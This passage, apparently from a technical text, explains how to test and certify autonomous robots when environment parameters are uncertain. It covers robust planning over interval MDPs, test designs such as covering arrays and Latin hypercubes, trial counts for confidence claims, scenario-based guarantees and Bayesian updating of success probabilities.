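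Convex optimisation greatly increased the number of parameters that tools could handle. *Synthesis in pMDPs* (2018) reported solving models with thousands of parameters, where earlier tools had managed a handful, and Cubuktepe and colleagues reached tens of thousands. These methods had to get round equations that multiply one unknown by another. On route A, for example, the chance of success from the depot is θ times the chance of success from between the gullies. If the current guess is 0.8 for both, the product is 0.64, and a straight-line formula is almost right near that guess but less accurate further away. For 0.85 and 0.85 it gives 0.72, against a true value of 0.7225. For 0.95 and 0.95 it gives 0.88, against 0.9025.

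Their faster method therefore replaces every product with its straight-line approximation and solves the resulting linear problem, allowing the answer to move only a limited distance from the last guess. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a model meets a requirement, then finds the true success probability at the new values. If that probability has improved, the search continues from the new values. Otherwise, the method shortens the permitted distance and tries again.

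In the largest case, a satellite must complete an orbit without hitting other objects. The model has 217,561 states and 10,042 parameters, and the method took 370 seconds to find values that met a 99.5% requirement. But those parameters are the probabilities with which the satellite's controller picks each manoeuvre. They are part of the design, so the engineers need only one good set of values. A tester with an unknown valley needs to know about all the values the valley might have, so she learns very little from one good value.

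She can still use the method to search instead for a parameter value at which the robot violates its requirement. She can then test any such value in simulation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because the search is local and can stall. When Cubuktepe and colleagues searched for values that would give 95% success in a smaller satellite model with 231 parameters, the method reached its 20-minute limit without finding any, which left open whether such values exist.

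### Planning for the worst value

So far the policy has been given. A planner can also look for the policy whose worst case over the declared range is best. For interval MDPs, the standard method is robust value iteration. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the guaranteed chance of success from there. The destination has the value 1 and every other state starts at 0. The planner then updates the values repeatedly by the rule

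Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · Vₙ(s′) ],

where U(s, a) contains every set of next-state probabilities that the intervals allow, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The planner chooses the best action, on the assumption that each action meets its worst admissible probabilities.

Suilen and colleagues give a short procedure for finding the inner minimum. The planner ranks the possible next states from worst to best and gives each its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the rest of the total of 1 to the worst state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on. Suppose an attempt leaves the robot stuck (value 0) with probability 0.1 to 0.3, back on the near side (value 0.5) with probability 0.05 to 0.3, or across (value 1) with probability 0.6 to 0.8. The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25. The planner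 adds 0.2 to "stuck", which reaches its limit of 0.3, and the remaining 0.05 to "near side", which rises to 0.1. "Across" stays at 0.6. The guaranteed value of the attempt is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.65.

In the two-route example, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.6 to 0.95. The procedure assumes the lowest value, 0.6, so "between the gullies" gets the value 0.6 in the first round. At the depot, route A still scores 0, because the state it leads to had the value 0 when the round began, and route B scores 0.72. In the second round, route A scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and route B stays at 0.72. A third round changes nothing. The robust policy is therefore route B, with a guaranteed success probability of 0.72. The calculation allows θ to differ between the two gullies, but this doesn't change route A's score. If the planner assumes the best admissible probabilities instead, route A scores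 0.90 and is the better choice.

The software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) carries out this calculation for large models, as does the model checker PRISM. In PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone*, a drone flies across a grid of 30 squares in wind that is less well known towards the right-hand side. The direct route passes next to an obstacle, while the detour goes through the poorly known wind. Readers widen the intervals step by step to find the point at which the direct route becomes the better worst-case choice. The average wind in the model stays the same throughout, so the drone switches routes because of the added uncertainty.

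What can be guaranteed may depend on whether a probability interval includes zero. Suppose a robot can keep trying to cross a gully forever without breaking. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.001, the robot is certain to get across eventually. If the lower bound is 0, the guaranteed probability of crossing is 0, because the true chance of success might be 0. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model stable if none of its possible transitions has a lower bound of 0. They show that standard MDP techniques carry over to stable models, even for complex requirements such as "keep returning to the depot". For unstable models, the calculation has to treat the problem as a game against an imagined opponent who can remove transitions altogether. Small positive lower bounds also make value iteration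 slow. With a bound of 0.001, a thousand rounds bring the robot's calculated probability of crossing only to 0.63, so stopping there would badly understate the correct value of 1.

A plan chosen for the worst case can perform much worse than the alternative when conditions are good. At θ = 0.95, the robot succeeds 72% of the time on route B but would succeed 90% of the time on route A. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) argue that planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative, because wind doesn't react to a drone's policy. They also point out that several policies may share the best worst case but perform differently in other conditions. If route B's success probability were 0.36 instead of 0.72, both routes would have a worst case of 0.36, and robust value iteration could return either, even though route A would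 be better at every θ above 0.6. Their algorithm breaks such ties by rejecting any policy if another does at least as well in all conditions and better in some, which takes little extra computation. It doesn't help with the actual two routes, because each is better over part of the range. Choosing between them requires either judging which values of θ are likely or deciding to insist on the worst-case guarantee.

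### Using the model to certify a system in stages

Bakirtzis and colleagues make such calculations part of approving a system for use. Their precedent is drug regulation, in which approval begins with limited uses under close supervision and widens as evidence comes in. They certify combinations of a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and expect to revise the list of permitted combinations repeatedly.

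Their process has three stages. In early-phase testing, designers check the software in the laboratory and build a model of the system and its surroundings. In transitional testing, they put the system in difficult real or realistic conditions, under tight control, to find where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system runs under supervision in its intended setting. Designers may return to an earlier stage depending on the results.

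In the drone example, the early-phase model is a grid whose squares stand for road intersections. The success figure of about 93% assumes that the grid is an adequate model, that the drone loses and regains its connection with equal probability, and that it follows the optimal policy, which Bakirtzis and colleagues compute for those parameter values. The figure therefore describes a drone whose planner has the right values. The two-route example shows how much having the right values can matter, since a planner that knows θ never does worse than 0.72, but a robot that always takes route A can fall to 0.36.

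The one-parameter model, which assumes that p₁ and p₂ are equal, also excludes the most dangerous places. A drone that regains its connection with probability p₂ at each step stays on the ground for 1/p₂ steps on average. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.1, it lands often but takes off again after about 10 steps. If p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.02, it lands just as often but stays down for about 50 steps, so the delivery robot has far longer to run into it. If the designers find such a case in transitional or confirmatory tests, they return to the early phase, even though their first calculation was correct for equal probabilities.

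The designers can also change the problem so that the parameters matter less. In a city with flat roofs where the drone can land safely, Bakirtzis and colleagues find a policy that succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂. The drone waits on a roof until it can cross safely to the next one. Because the wait may be very long, they suggest adding the battery's charge to the model. This could change which places are acceptable.

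### What the model leaves out

All of these results are about the model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and gives an example of a fault that a simple model would miss. A self-driving car has to make a sharp turn while merging into traffic. Its controller turns the wheels slowly at low speed to protect the steering system, so the car drifts off the planned path and towards a concrete barrier. The safety system brakes, which lowers the speed and restricts the steering even more, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. Each component works as designed. A model with the states "before the turn" and "after the turn" could assign the failure a probability, but it couldn't be used to predict the failure from the design, and no calculation over θ would reveal the cause.

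The formulas above assume that the robot does the same thing whenever it is in the same state, but a robot that learns during its missions may not. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes memoryless policies, which fit this assumption, from finite-memory policies, under which the robot acts on the current state and a "mode" that it updates as it goes. To calculate a success curve for a policy with memory, the tester has to include the memory in the state.

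Suppose the robot starts with route A, keeps using it as long as it succeeds, and switches to route B for good after its first failure, with a crew recovering it each time. "Depot" must then become two states, one for a robot that has never failed and one for a robot that has. The second mission succeeds with probability

θ² · θ² + (1 − θ²) · 0.72.

If θ is 0.6, the robot's chance of success rises from 0.36 on the first mission to 0.59 on the second and 0.72 by the tenth. If θ is 0.95, it falls from 0.90 on the first mission to 0.79 on the tenth, because one piece of bad luck is enough to make the robot abandon the better route permanently. The tester can therefore establish, before running any trials, that the same learning rule raises the chance of success on bad ground and lowers it on good ground.

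Memory makes the model larger. When Cubuktepe and colleagues gave the controller in one satellite model five memory values, the model grew from 6,265 states and 231 parameters to 31,325 states and 2,555 parameters. A robot that counts its successes and failures over up to 20 crossings can hold 231 pairs of counts. The tester may have to combine each pair with every location, which is still manageable. A robot that adjusts thousands of weights in a neural network after every crossing has too many possible memories to list, so the tester has to find its success curve by running the software itself at chosen values of θ.

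## Which parameter values should be tried, and how often?

When a tester can't calculate a success curve, she has to run the robot at some parameter values and infer what happens at the others. Suppose six conditions might affect the supply robot: slope, rainfall, soil softness, temperature, light and grass height. With five levels of each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A full grid tests every combination, so 50 trials at each would total 781,250. A simulator that runs one trial per second would take nine days to finish them. In the field, at ten minutes per trial, they would take almost 15 years.

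Even the full grid has gaps between its levels. If the tester tries rainfall of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 mm and the ground collapses at 12 mm, she'll see the success rate drop between 10 and 15 mm but won't know exactly where. Using ten levels of each condition would narrow the gaps, but the grid would grow to a million settings.

### Factorial and response-surface designs

A two-level factorial design uses only the lowest and highest level of each condition, which gives 2⁶ = 64 settings for six conditions. Half of them have heavy rain and half have none, so every trial helps to estimate the effect of rain, and the same trials help to estimate the effects of the other five conditions. The tester can also check whether rain does more harm on steep ground, but she can't see what happens between the extremes. The river boat described earlier completes 54% of its missions at both ends of the range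 of currents and slightly more in between, so a two-level design would suggest that the current has no effect.

Response-surface designs add middle values so that the tester can fit a curved surface to the results. A common one is the face-centred central composite design. For six conditions, it has 64 settings with every condition at an extreme, 12 with one condition at an extreme and the rest at their middle values, and a few repeats with every condition at its middle value. With four repeats, that makes 80 runs. The fitted surface is usually a smooth quadratic, so it can still miss a sudden collapse in performance.

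In *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cheney and King (2020) chose their test design in stages at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. In their simulation, one or two drones searched an area for targets and then flew lower to confirm what they had found. They began with eight factors, including search speed, altitude, sensor quality and the number of targets. A two-level factorial would have needed 256 runs, so they first used a 12-run screening design, which estimates only roughly which factors matter most. Speed dominated the results, because a drone flying at 15 m/s used so much fuel that it covered only a small part of the area. They lowered the top speed to 10 m/s and fixed the altitude and the sensor's field of view, which left six factors and 64 runs. Those runs showed curvature, so they switched to an 80-run face-centred design. They ran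 it twice for the single drone and twice for each level of cooperation between two drones.

Their results therefore apply only to one altitude and to speeds up to 10 m/s. Two runs per setting may be enough for measurements such as mission time, but if a tester records only success or failure, the measured success rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Poorly chosen levels can waste runs even in a small design. In *Probability Driven Experimental Design for Autonomous Systems*, Jones (2011) reports on tests of a simulated underwater vehicle at the Draper Laboratory. His team varied the speed of the current, its direction, and the mismatch between the seabed and the vehicle's map. They tested all eight combinations of the lowest and highest levels, added four runs at the centre of the ranges, and repeated the design with injected faults such as a failed sonar. The lowest current speed was zero,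 where direction makes no difference, so the eight combinations contained only six distinct conditions. At the highest speed, 4 knots, the current from one direction was too strong for the vehicle, and Jones suspected that these runs were biasing the results. The tests did show that map errors had a significant effect when a sonar failed, presumably because the vehicle then had to rely on its map.

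### Covering combinations

Some conditions, such as map errors and sonar failures, do more harm together. To test such combinations, a tester can choose settings so that every pair of values from two different conditions occurs at least once. Six conditions with five values each form 15 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 375. One setting covers 15 pairs of values, so the tester needs at least 25 settings.

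Twenty-five tests are enough to cover every pair of levels when there are six conditions with five levels each. A tester can number the levels of each condition from 0 to 4 and let a and b each take all five values, which gives 25 combinations. For each combination, she sets the six conditions to a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The levels of any two conditions determine a and b, so each pair of levels for those conditions occurs in exactly one test.

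In an orthogonal array, every pair occurs equally often, while a covering array only has to include each pair at least once. NIST (2016), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that a covering array always exists and is never larger than the orthogonal one. It can be much smaller when the conditions have different numbers of levels. For six conditions with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 levels, the full grid has 3,360 settings and an orthogonal array needs at least 1,680, but a covering array needs only 56. NIST publishes tables of ready-to-use covering arrays.

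The strength of an array is the number of factors in the combinations it covers. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, part of the manual for a statistics program, explains that testers can use an array of strength t to detect failures caused by combinations of up to t factors. The 25 settings have strength 2. If the robot fails only when heavy rain, soft soil and a steep slope occur together, the 25 settings have a one-in-five chance of including that combination, because they contain 25 of the 125 possible combinations of rain, soil and slope values. Covering every combination of three values takes 125 settings.

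These arrays come from software testing, where the same input usually gives the same result, but a robot's results vary from trial to trial. If a pair of values lowers the robot's chance of success to 40%, a single trial with that pair could still succeed and lead the tester to conclude that the pair is harmless.

### Latin hypercubes and random draws

With a Latin hypercube, the tester chooses the number of settings. For 25 settings, she divides the range of each condition into 25 slices, uses each slice once, and matches the slices of different conditions at random. She then has 25 different amounts of rainfall instead of five, which makes it much easier to locate a collapse at 12 mm if rain alone causes it. However, random matching can miss some combinations. The probability that none of the 25 settings has both rainfall and slope in their top fifth is 29%, compared with 36% for 25 independent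 random draws.

Independent draws cover the range less evenly, but they support a simple statistical claim about untried environments, provided that the tester draws from the same distribution that the robot will face in use. The number of draws needed for such a claim doesn't depend on the number of parameters. However, independent draws can easily miss rare conditions. If 1% of environments have deep snow, 59 draws have a 55% chance of including none of them. Testers who are looking for failures can instead use earlier results to choose where to test next.

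### Situations that nobody listed

Each of these designs requires someone to list the conditions first. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a crash. It adjusts its driving for grass, but the grass is covered in snow, and the robot skids towards a group of children. A covering array containing every pair of listed values would still miss this failure if nobody had listed snow.

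They propose measuring how many kinds of external situation the tests include. The macro version classifies situations by what is on the map and in the mission, for example whether there is a parked car. The micro version classifies them by what the robot gets into during the run, such as overtaking that car. If the supply robot always takes route B, it never reaches the gullies. A hundred trials in heavy rain would then cover "gullies in heavy rain" at the macro level but provide no evidence about crossing a gully.

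Any coverage measure also relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot behaves the same way in all the situations the tester groups together. A tester who treats slopes of 10 to 15 degrees as a single level, for example, assumes that the robot won't start to slide at 13. Alexander and colleagues want a theory to justify such groupings, based for instance on what has caused trouble for similar robots. They also warn that a set of easy tests, each including one element, can reach full coverage, and suggest planting faults in the robot to see how many the tests reveal. NIST (2022) considers existing coverage measures badly inadequate for autonomous systems and is developing measures based on combinations of inputs.

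### How many trials at each setting

For n independent trials at one setting, the standard error of the observed success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success probability. With 50 trials, it is 0.071 if p is 0.5 and 0.042 if p is 0.9. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

When θ is 0.8, the true success probability is 0.64 on route A and 0.72 on route B, so route B is clearly better. With 50 trials, though, the standard error for route A is 0.068, and there is about a 15% chance that route A will succeed in at least 36 trials and appear at least as good as route B.

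A tester who only wants to show that the success rate is high enough can use a simpler calculation. If the true rate at a setting were below 0.95, the chance of 59 successes in 59 trials would be below

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

If a robot succeeds in all 59 trials, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 0.95. Fifty-eight trials are just too few, because a robot with a success rate of 0.95 would pass them all with probability 0.051. The 95% confidence means that the procedure would wrongly pass a robot with a lower rate less than 5% of the time. Calculating the probability that this particular robot is good enough would require a prior. If the tester wants to allow one failure, she needs 93 trials and has to decide this before she starts.

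The result applies only to the setting at which she ran the trials. Testing more settings also makes it more likely that the robot will pass at one of them by luck. If its true success rate were just under 0.95 at each of 25 settings, it would have a 71% chance of achieving 59 straight successes in at least one of them. To keep that chance below 5%, she would need to require 121 straight successes at each setting, for a total of 3,025 trials.

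### Environments and trials are two separate samples

In the field, the tester usually can't set θ. She visits valleys, each with its own value of θ, and runs some trials in each. This gives her two samples, one of valleys and one of trials within each valley, and running many trials doesn't make up for visiting few valleys.

Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time in half of all valleys and 40% of the time in the other half, for an average of 65%. If the tester runs 50 trials in each of ten randomly chosen valleys, the standard error of her overall success rate is 0.081. If she runs one trial in each of 500 valleys, it is only 0.021. The usual formula for 500 trials gives 0.021 in both cases, which is far too low for the ten valleys. Running a hundred times as many trials in the same ten valleys would lower the standard error only from 0.081 to 0.079.

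The 59-trial calculation also applies to valleys. Suppose the tester draws 59 valleys at random, knows the robot's exact success probability in each, and finds that all 59 meet a requirement of 72%. If fewer than 95% of all valleys met the requirement, the chance of all 59 meeting it would be below 0.0485. She can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 95% of valleys meet it. But she will rarely know the exact success probabilities, and she would need to run trials in each valley to estimate them.

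If she runs only one trial in each of the 59 valleys and all succeed, she can instead claim that the next mission in a new valley has at least a 95% chance of success. That chance is an average over valleys, so the claim would be true if every valley had a success rate of 96%, but also if the robot always succeeded in 96% of valleys and always failed in the other 4%.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, discuss when each kind of claim is useful. The claim about the next outcome matters when even one failure is unacceptable, as in some medical decisions. The owner of a new warehouse can tolerate an occasional failure and cares more about whether a robot will work well there over the long run. They also point out that only one trial from each environment can count towards the claim about the next outcome,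 because repeated trials in the same environment aren't independent evidence about new ones.

### A guarantee that covers both samples

Yannik Schnitzer, Alessandro Abate and David Parker deal with both kinds of sampling error in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They assume that a tester can sample environments from an unknown distribution and record runs in each, but never sees the parameter values or the transition probabilities. The tester trains a policy on one set of environments, the training set, and evaluates it on a separate verification set, because a policy tends to look too good in the environments it was trained on.

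In each verification environment, she counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. If the robot attempted a crossing 1,000 times and succeeded 800 times, she estimates the probability of success as 0.8. She puts a confidence interval around each estimate, which gives an interval MDP, and makes the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − γ, every one contains the true probability. She then calculates the policy's worst-case performance within the intervals, which is a lower bound on its true performance in that environment with probability at least 1 − γ.

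With N environments there are N lower bounds, and the lowest of them, J̃, is the performance that she guarantees. The risk is the probability that the policy will do worse than J̃ in a new environment. At confidence 1 − η, the risk is at most ε, where ε solves

[Σ from i = K to N of C(N, i) (1 − γ)ⁱ γᴺ⁻ⁱ] − (1 − η) = Σ from i = 0 to N − K of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments from N, and K is the number of lower bounds that must be valid. The sum on the left is the chance that at least K of the bounds are valid. If the tester knew every performance exactly, γ would be 0, K could equal N, and the equation would reduce to η = (1 − ε)ᴺ. With η and ε both at 0.05, the tester would need 59 environments, as before.

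In their experiments, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker set γ to 0.0001 and η to 0.01, and usually used 300 verification environments. The chance that all 300 lower bounds are valid is then only guaranteed to be at least about 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%, which is less than the 99% confidence they wanted. They therefore let K be slightly smaller than N, which allows a few bounds to be wrong but makes ε slightly higher. With 300 environments, the resulting risk bound was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% if the performances had been known exactly.

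They tested the method on six benchmarks: a drone flying among obstacles, aircraft collision avoidance, a network protocol, a semi-autonomous vehicle with unreliable communication, a betting game, and a chain of states in which a failed step sends the system back to the start. The drone model has 15 parameters and 4,096 states. After up to a million simulated runs in each environment, the method guaranteed the drone a success probability of at least 0.71, while its true probability in the worst of the 300 environments was 0.711. On all six benchmarks, the guarantee was within about 1.1% of the true worst value.

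Schnitzer, Abate and Parker then drew 1,000 new environments for each benchmark. The policies did worse than guaranteed in 0.2% to 0.5% of them, well below the risk bound of 2.7% (5.5% for the network protocol, which had only 150 verification environments). The bound is higher mostly because it must hold with high confidence. On average, a new environment has a 1-in-301 chance (0.3%) of being worse than all of 300 earlier ones, but the bound must also hold for most testers who happen to draw 300 unusually easy environments.

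A tester can get a higher performance guarantee by discarding the worst environments and accepting more risk. The risk bound for the 300-environment benchmarks rises from 2.7% to 5.2% if she discards five, and to 7.5% if she discards ten. She should choose how many to discard beforehand, since the theorem requires a number fixed in advance. A small risk bound doesn't mean that the policy performs well. One training method produced a policy for the semi-autonomous vehicle with the same 2.7% bound but a guaranteed success probability of 0.0002.

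A million runs in each of 300 environments is possible only in simulation. Known links between transitions can reduce the number of runs needed. If both gullies on route A have the same θ, the tester can pool their crossings, so 100 at each gully count as 200 for estimating θ. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker pool data this way whenever two transitions have the same formula. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses more general links, with a series of approximations that trade accuracy for speed. It reports much tighter estimates than those obtained by learning each interval separately.

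Schnitzer and colleagues also show how to do without the model, by calculating a lower bound on the probability of success in each environment directly from the share of successful runs. In one of their experiments, an agent can reach its target by a short route over a slippery bridge or a longer route over a bridge that is usually less slippery. With 200 environments and 1,000 runs in each, the resulting guarantees correctly showed that the longer route was safer. They were also tighter than guarantees from interval MDPs with the same data, especially on a larger map. A larger model has more transitions to estimate, so each interval has to be wider to keep the same overall confidence.

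With this version, the tester can calculate how many trials a field campaign needs. Suppose she wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot's success rate is at least 95% in at least 95% of valleys. If she sets γ to 0.0001, she needs 180 successes without a failure in each valley to show that the robot meets the requirement there. By the equation above, she needs 61 valleys, for a total of 10,980 trials. Even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 16% chance of 180 straight successes in any one valley, so a realistic campaign would have to allow for some failures and run more trials.

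All these guarantees assume that the tester draws environments independently from the distribution the robot will meet. In the drone benchmark, each parameter came from a distribution concentrated on low values, with a mean of about 0.17, so the 2.7% figure applies only to conditions drawn the same way. If a tester chooses only the valleys closest to her base, the guarantee will not cover other valleys, however many trials she runs.

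### How the weights change the result

As with the earlier mix of dry and wet trials, the average of a sweep depends on the tester's weights. Suppose she tries route A at five values of θ and, to keep things simple, finds the exact success probability at each:

| θ | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

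When all levels are weighted equally, route A averages 0.64, so route B looks better. At the top two levels alone, route A averages 0.86 and looks better by a wide margin. Only the weighting has changed, so a supplier who tests mostly on firm ground can honestly report the higher figure.

Giving the five levels equal weight also differs from treating all values in the declared range as equally likely, which gave route A an average of 0.61. Three of the five levels are at 0.8 or above, although less than half of the range is. Drawing values at random doesn't remove the problem, because the weights then depend on the distribution the tester draws from.

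She can instead calculate what weighting would change the decision. Suppose the top two levels have equal weights, and so do the other three. Route A then has the higher average only when the top two together have more than 62% of the weight. Someone who knows that the valley is dry on nine days out of ten can use that 62% threshold, even if the tester has never been there.

### What a campaign should report

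The basic result of a sweep is therefore the number of successes and trials at each setting, with a confidence interval for the success rate. If the tester adds an average, she should state the weights and their source. She should also report the worst setting separately, because an average can hide it.

The report should give the number of environments and the number of trials in each as separate figures. A reader can work out how much the campaign shows about new valleys from "ten valleys with 50 trials in each", but not from "500 trials". The report should also explain how the tester chose the valleys, since the claim about 95% of environments requires them to be drawn at random. To be meaningful, a guarantee must include the performance level, the risk, the confidence, and the population of environments to which it applies.

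Finally, readers need to know which conditions the tester held fixed and whether the tests covered all pairs of values, all triples, or larger combinations. A campaign that covered every pair of values at a single temperature may have missed a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, and it provides no evidence about how the robot behaves at other temperatures.

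## How do trial results change what is known about the parameters?

After a campaign, the tester can use Bayes' rule to combine the counts of successes and trials with her prior. She multiplies the prior weight of each value of θ by the probability of the observed results at that value, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

When each trial either succeeds or fails, a Beta prior over the success probability θ makes updating easy. Beta(a, b) gives each θ a weight proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a / (a + b). After s successes and f failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior. The uniform prior, under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, is Beta(1, 1).

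Suppose the supply robot attempts 20 crossings on dry ground and succeeds in 18. If the tester starts, for simplicity, from a uniform prior on 0 to 1, her posterior is Beta(19, 3). Its mean is 19/22, or 0.864, and the middle 95% of the probability lies between about 0.70 and 0.97. To get the expected success probability of route A, which crosses two gullies with the same θ, she averages θ² over the posterior:

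(19 × 20) / (22 × 23) = 0.751.

This average is above the 0.72 of route B, so a tester who goes by it sends the robot along route A. A cautious tester looks at the lower end of the interval, where route A succeeds only 49% of the time, and chooses route B. Both have the same data and posterior, under which there is a 64% chance that route A is better. More data could lead them to the same choice, but for now their choice depends on how much they mind a bad outcome.

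The average also depends on the prior. If the tester starts from a uniform prior over the declared range of 0.6 to 0.95, the same 20 crossings give route A an expected success probability of 0.735. If she starts from Beta(7, 3), perhaps because a similar robot did badly, the figure is 0.699 and she should choose route B. With 20 crossings, a fairly mild prior can reverse the decision.

### Combining results from different ground

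The robot then attempts ten crossings on wet ground and succeeds in six. If the tester pools all 30 crossings, her posterior is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78. If she uses only the wet crossings, it is Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58 and a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.83.

The pooled estimate is too low for dry ground and too high for wet ground if the two differ. With pooling, route A has an expected success probability of 0.62, so the robot should always take route B. With separate estimates, it should take route A on dry days and route B on wet ones, although the wet estimate is based on only ten crossings.

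Partial pooling is a compromise. The tester assumes that each location has its own θ, but that all the values come from a common distribution with mean m. Her estimate for a location with s successes in n crossings is then

(n₀ · m + s) / (n₀ + n),

where n₀ is the number of crossings that the common mean is worth. Suppose m is 0.8, the overall success rate, and n₀ is 10. The estimate for wet ground is then (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.70, and the estimate for dry ground is (8 + 18) / 30 = 0.87. The location with less data moves further towards the common mean. If n₀ is very large, this amounts to full pooling, and if it is 0, the locations are separate.

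The tester can estimate n₀ if she has visited enough locations. Suppose she runs ten crossings in each of many valleys and the robot succeeds 80% of the time overall. Even if all the valleys had the same θ, their observed success rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the observed standard deviation is close to 0.13, she has little evidence that the valleys differ and can pool their results heavily, but if it is 0.25, the valleys clearly differ. With just one dry site and one wet site, she has almost no evidence about n₀, so its value is largely her own choice.

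Partial pooling also assumes she had no reason beforehand to expect one location to be better than another. That may be reasonable for two wet valleys nobody has visited, but not for wet and dry ground. When locations differ in wetness, she would do better to include wetness in the formula for θ and partially pool the remaining differences between the valleys.

In *Local-Global Interval MDPs for Efficient Motion Planning with Learnable Uncertainty*, Jiang, Zhao and Coogan compared local and global learning in simulation. A robot had to visit checkpoints and avoid hazards while uneven terrain pushed it off course. It learned how strong the pushes were with Gaussian processes, which predict a quantity at unvisited places from measurements elsewhere. With a separate Gaussian process for each region, the robot started with a guaranteed 19% chance of completing its task. It collected data until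 the figure passed the required 99%, and finished after 2,759 steps. With a single process for the whole area, the uncertainty was so high that the planner found no safe route for collecting data.

The result supports treating different kinds of terrain separately, but Jiang and colleagues assumed that the robot knew in advance where the terrain changed. A tester who doesn't know where the mud begins also has to estimate the boundary from the same crossings.

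### Old data and sudden changes

The Beta update uses only the totals. If the robot fails twice in 20 crossings, the posterior is the same whether the failures came at random or in the last two crossings, after it started to rain. This is fine if θ is fixed, but if θ drifts, old results come from conditions that no longer hold.

One remedy is to give old results less weight. Suppose the 20 dry crossings took place two days before the ten wet ones, and the tester halves the weight of her data each day. The 18 successes and two failures from the dry crossings then count as 4.5 and 0.5. With the uniform prior and the wet results, the posterior mean is 11.5/17, or 0.68, between the pooled estimate and the estimate from the wet crossings alone. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* mentions earlier work that uses such "ageing factors" to track changing probabilities.

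Because older trials are discounted, the estimate never becomes very precise. If the robot makes 20 crossings every day and each crossing's weight halves daily, the total weight of the data never exceeds that of 40 new crossings, even after a year. Slower discounting gives a steadier estimate but one that takes longer to reflect changes in the ground, so the tester has to judge how fast θ can drift.

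Discounting isn't well suited to abrupt changes. Suppose the robot succeeds in 180 of 200 crossings, then a storm soaks the valley and it succeeds in only 12 of the next 20. Without discounting, the posterior mean is still 0.87. The latest 20 crossings alone would give 0.59. If θ were still 0.9, the chance of 12 or fewer successes in 20 would be about 1 in 2,400, so the tester has good reason to conclude that something has changed and restart her counts.

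Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to systems whose models are rechecked while they run, in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*. Any such detector has to balance false alarms against delay. A tester who examines the last 20 crossings after every new one is more likely to see an unusual run by chance, so she needs a stricter threshold than for a single check. Restarting the counts after a false alarm would discard 200 good crossings.

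### When results contradict the prior

The ten wet crossings are weak evidence that wet ground differs from dry ground. If θ were the same on both, the tester's Beta(19, 3) posterior would give about a 7% chance of six or fewer successes in ten crossings. The dry and wet results together are only about twice as likely if the two kinds of ground have separate values of θ, each with a uniform prior, as they are if both share one value. Her knowledge of mud is a better reason for separating them than these 30 crossings are.

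A single prior can hide this kind of conflict. Suppose the tester expects a θ of 0.9 and gives this expectation the weight of 20 crossings. After six successes in ten crossings, her estimate is (18 + 6) / 30 = 0.8, which does not show that the results surprised her. Using a set of priors can make the conflict visible. For example, she could set her expected θ between 0.85 and 0.95 and its weight between 10 and 50 crossings, then calculate the estimate for every combination and report the lowest and highest.

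If 18 of 20 crossings succeed, as she expected, the range of estimates narrows to between 0.86 and 0.94. If only six of ten succeed, it widens to between 0.73 and 0.89, because a prior with the weight of ten crossings moves a long way towards the observed rate, while one with the weight of 50 hardly moves.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* bases the alarm mentioned earlier on this effect. Its underwater vehicle has to find a panel of valves and turn their handles. While searching, it may find the panel or enter muddy water, where it can't see well and may suffer a catastrophic failure. The model has six states and eight unknown probabilities. For each probability except that of catastrophic failure, the user gives a range of expected values and a range of weights.

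The researchers simulated 49 missions with fixed true values and used the results to update the priors. For example, the vehicle made 1,566 moves at the first of its two search speeds, and 301 of them took it into low visibility. The prior put the probability of such a move between 0.1 and 0.5 and counted as much as 100 to 300 observed moves. The update narrowed the range to between 0.18 and 0.24, which includes the true value of 0.2.

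These ranges don't always contain the true value. For another parameter, the true value was 0.001, at the edge of the prior range, but the updated range ran from 0.0014 to 0.0032. An updated range shows how much the average estimate depends on which prior is chosen from the set. It doesn't account for random variation in the data, so it isn't a 95% interval.

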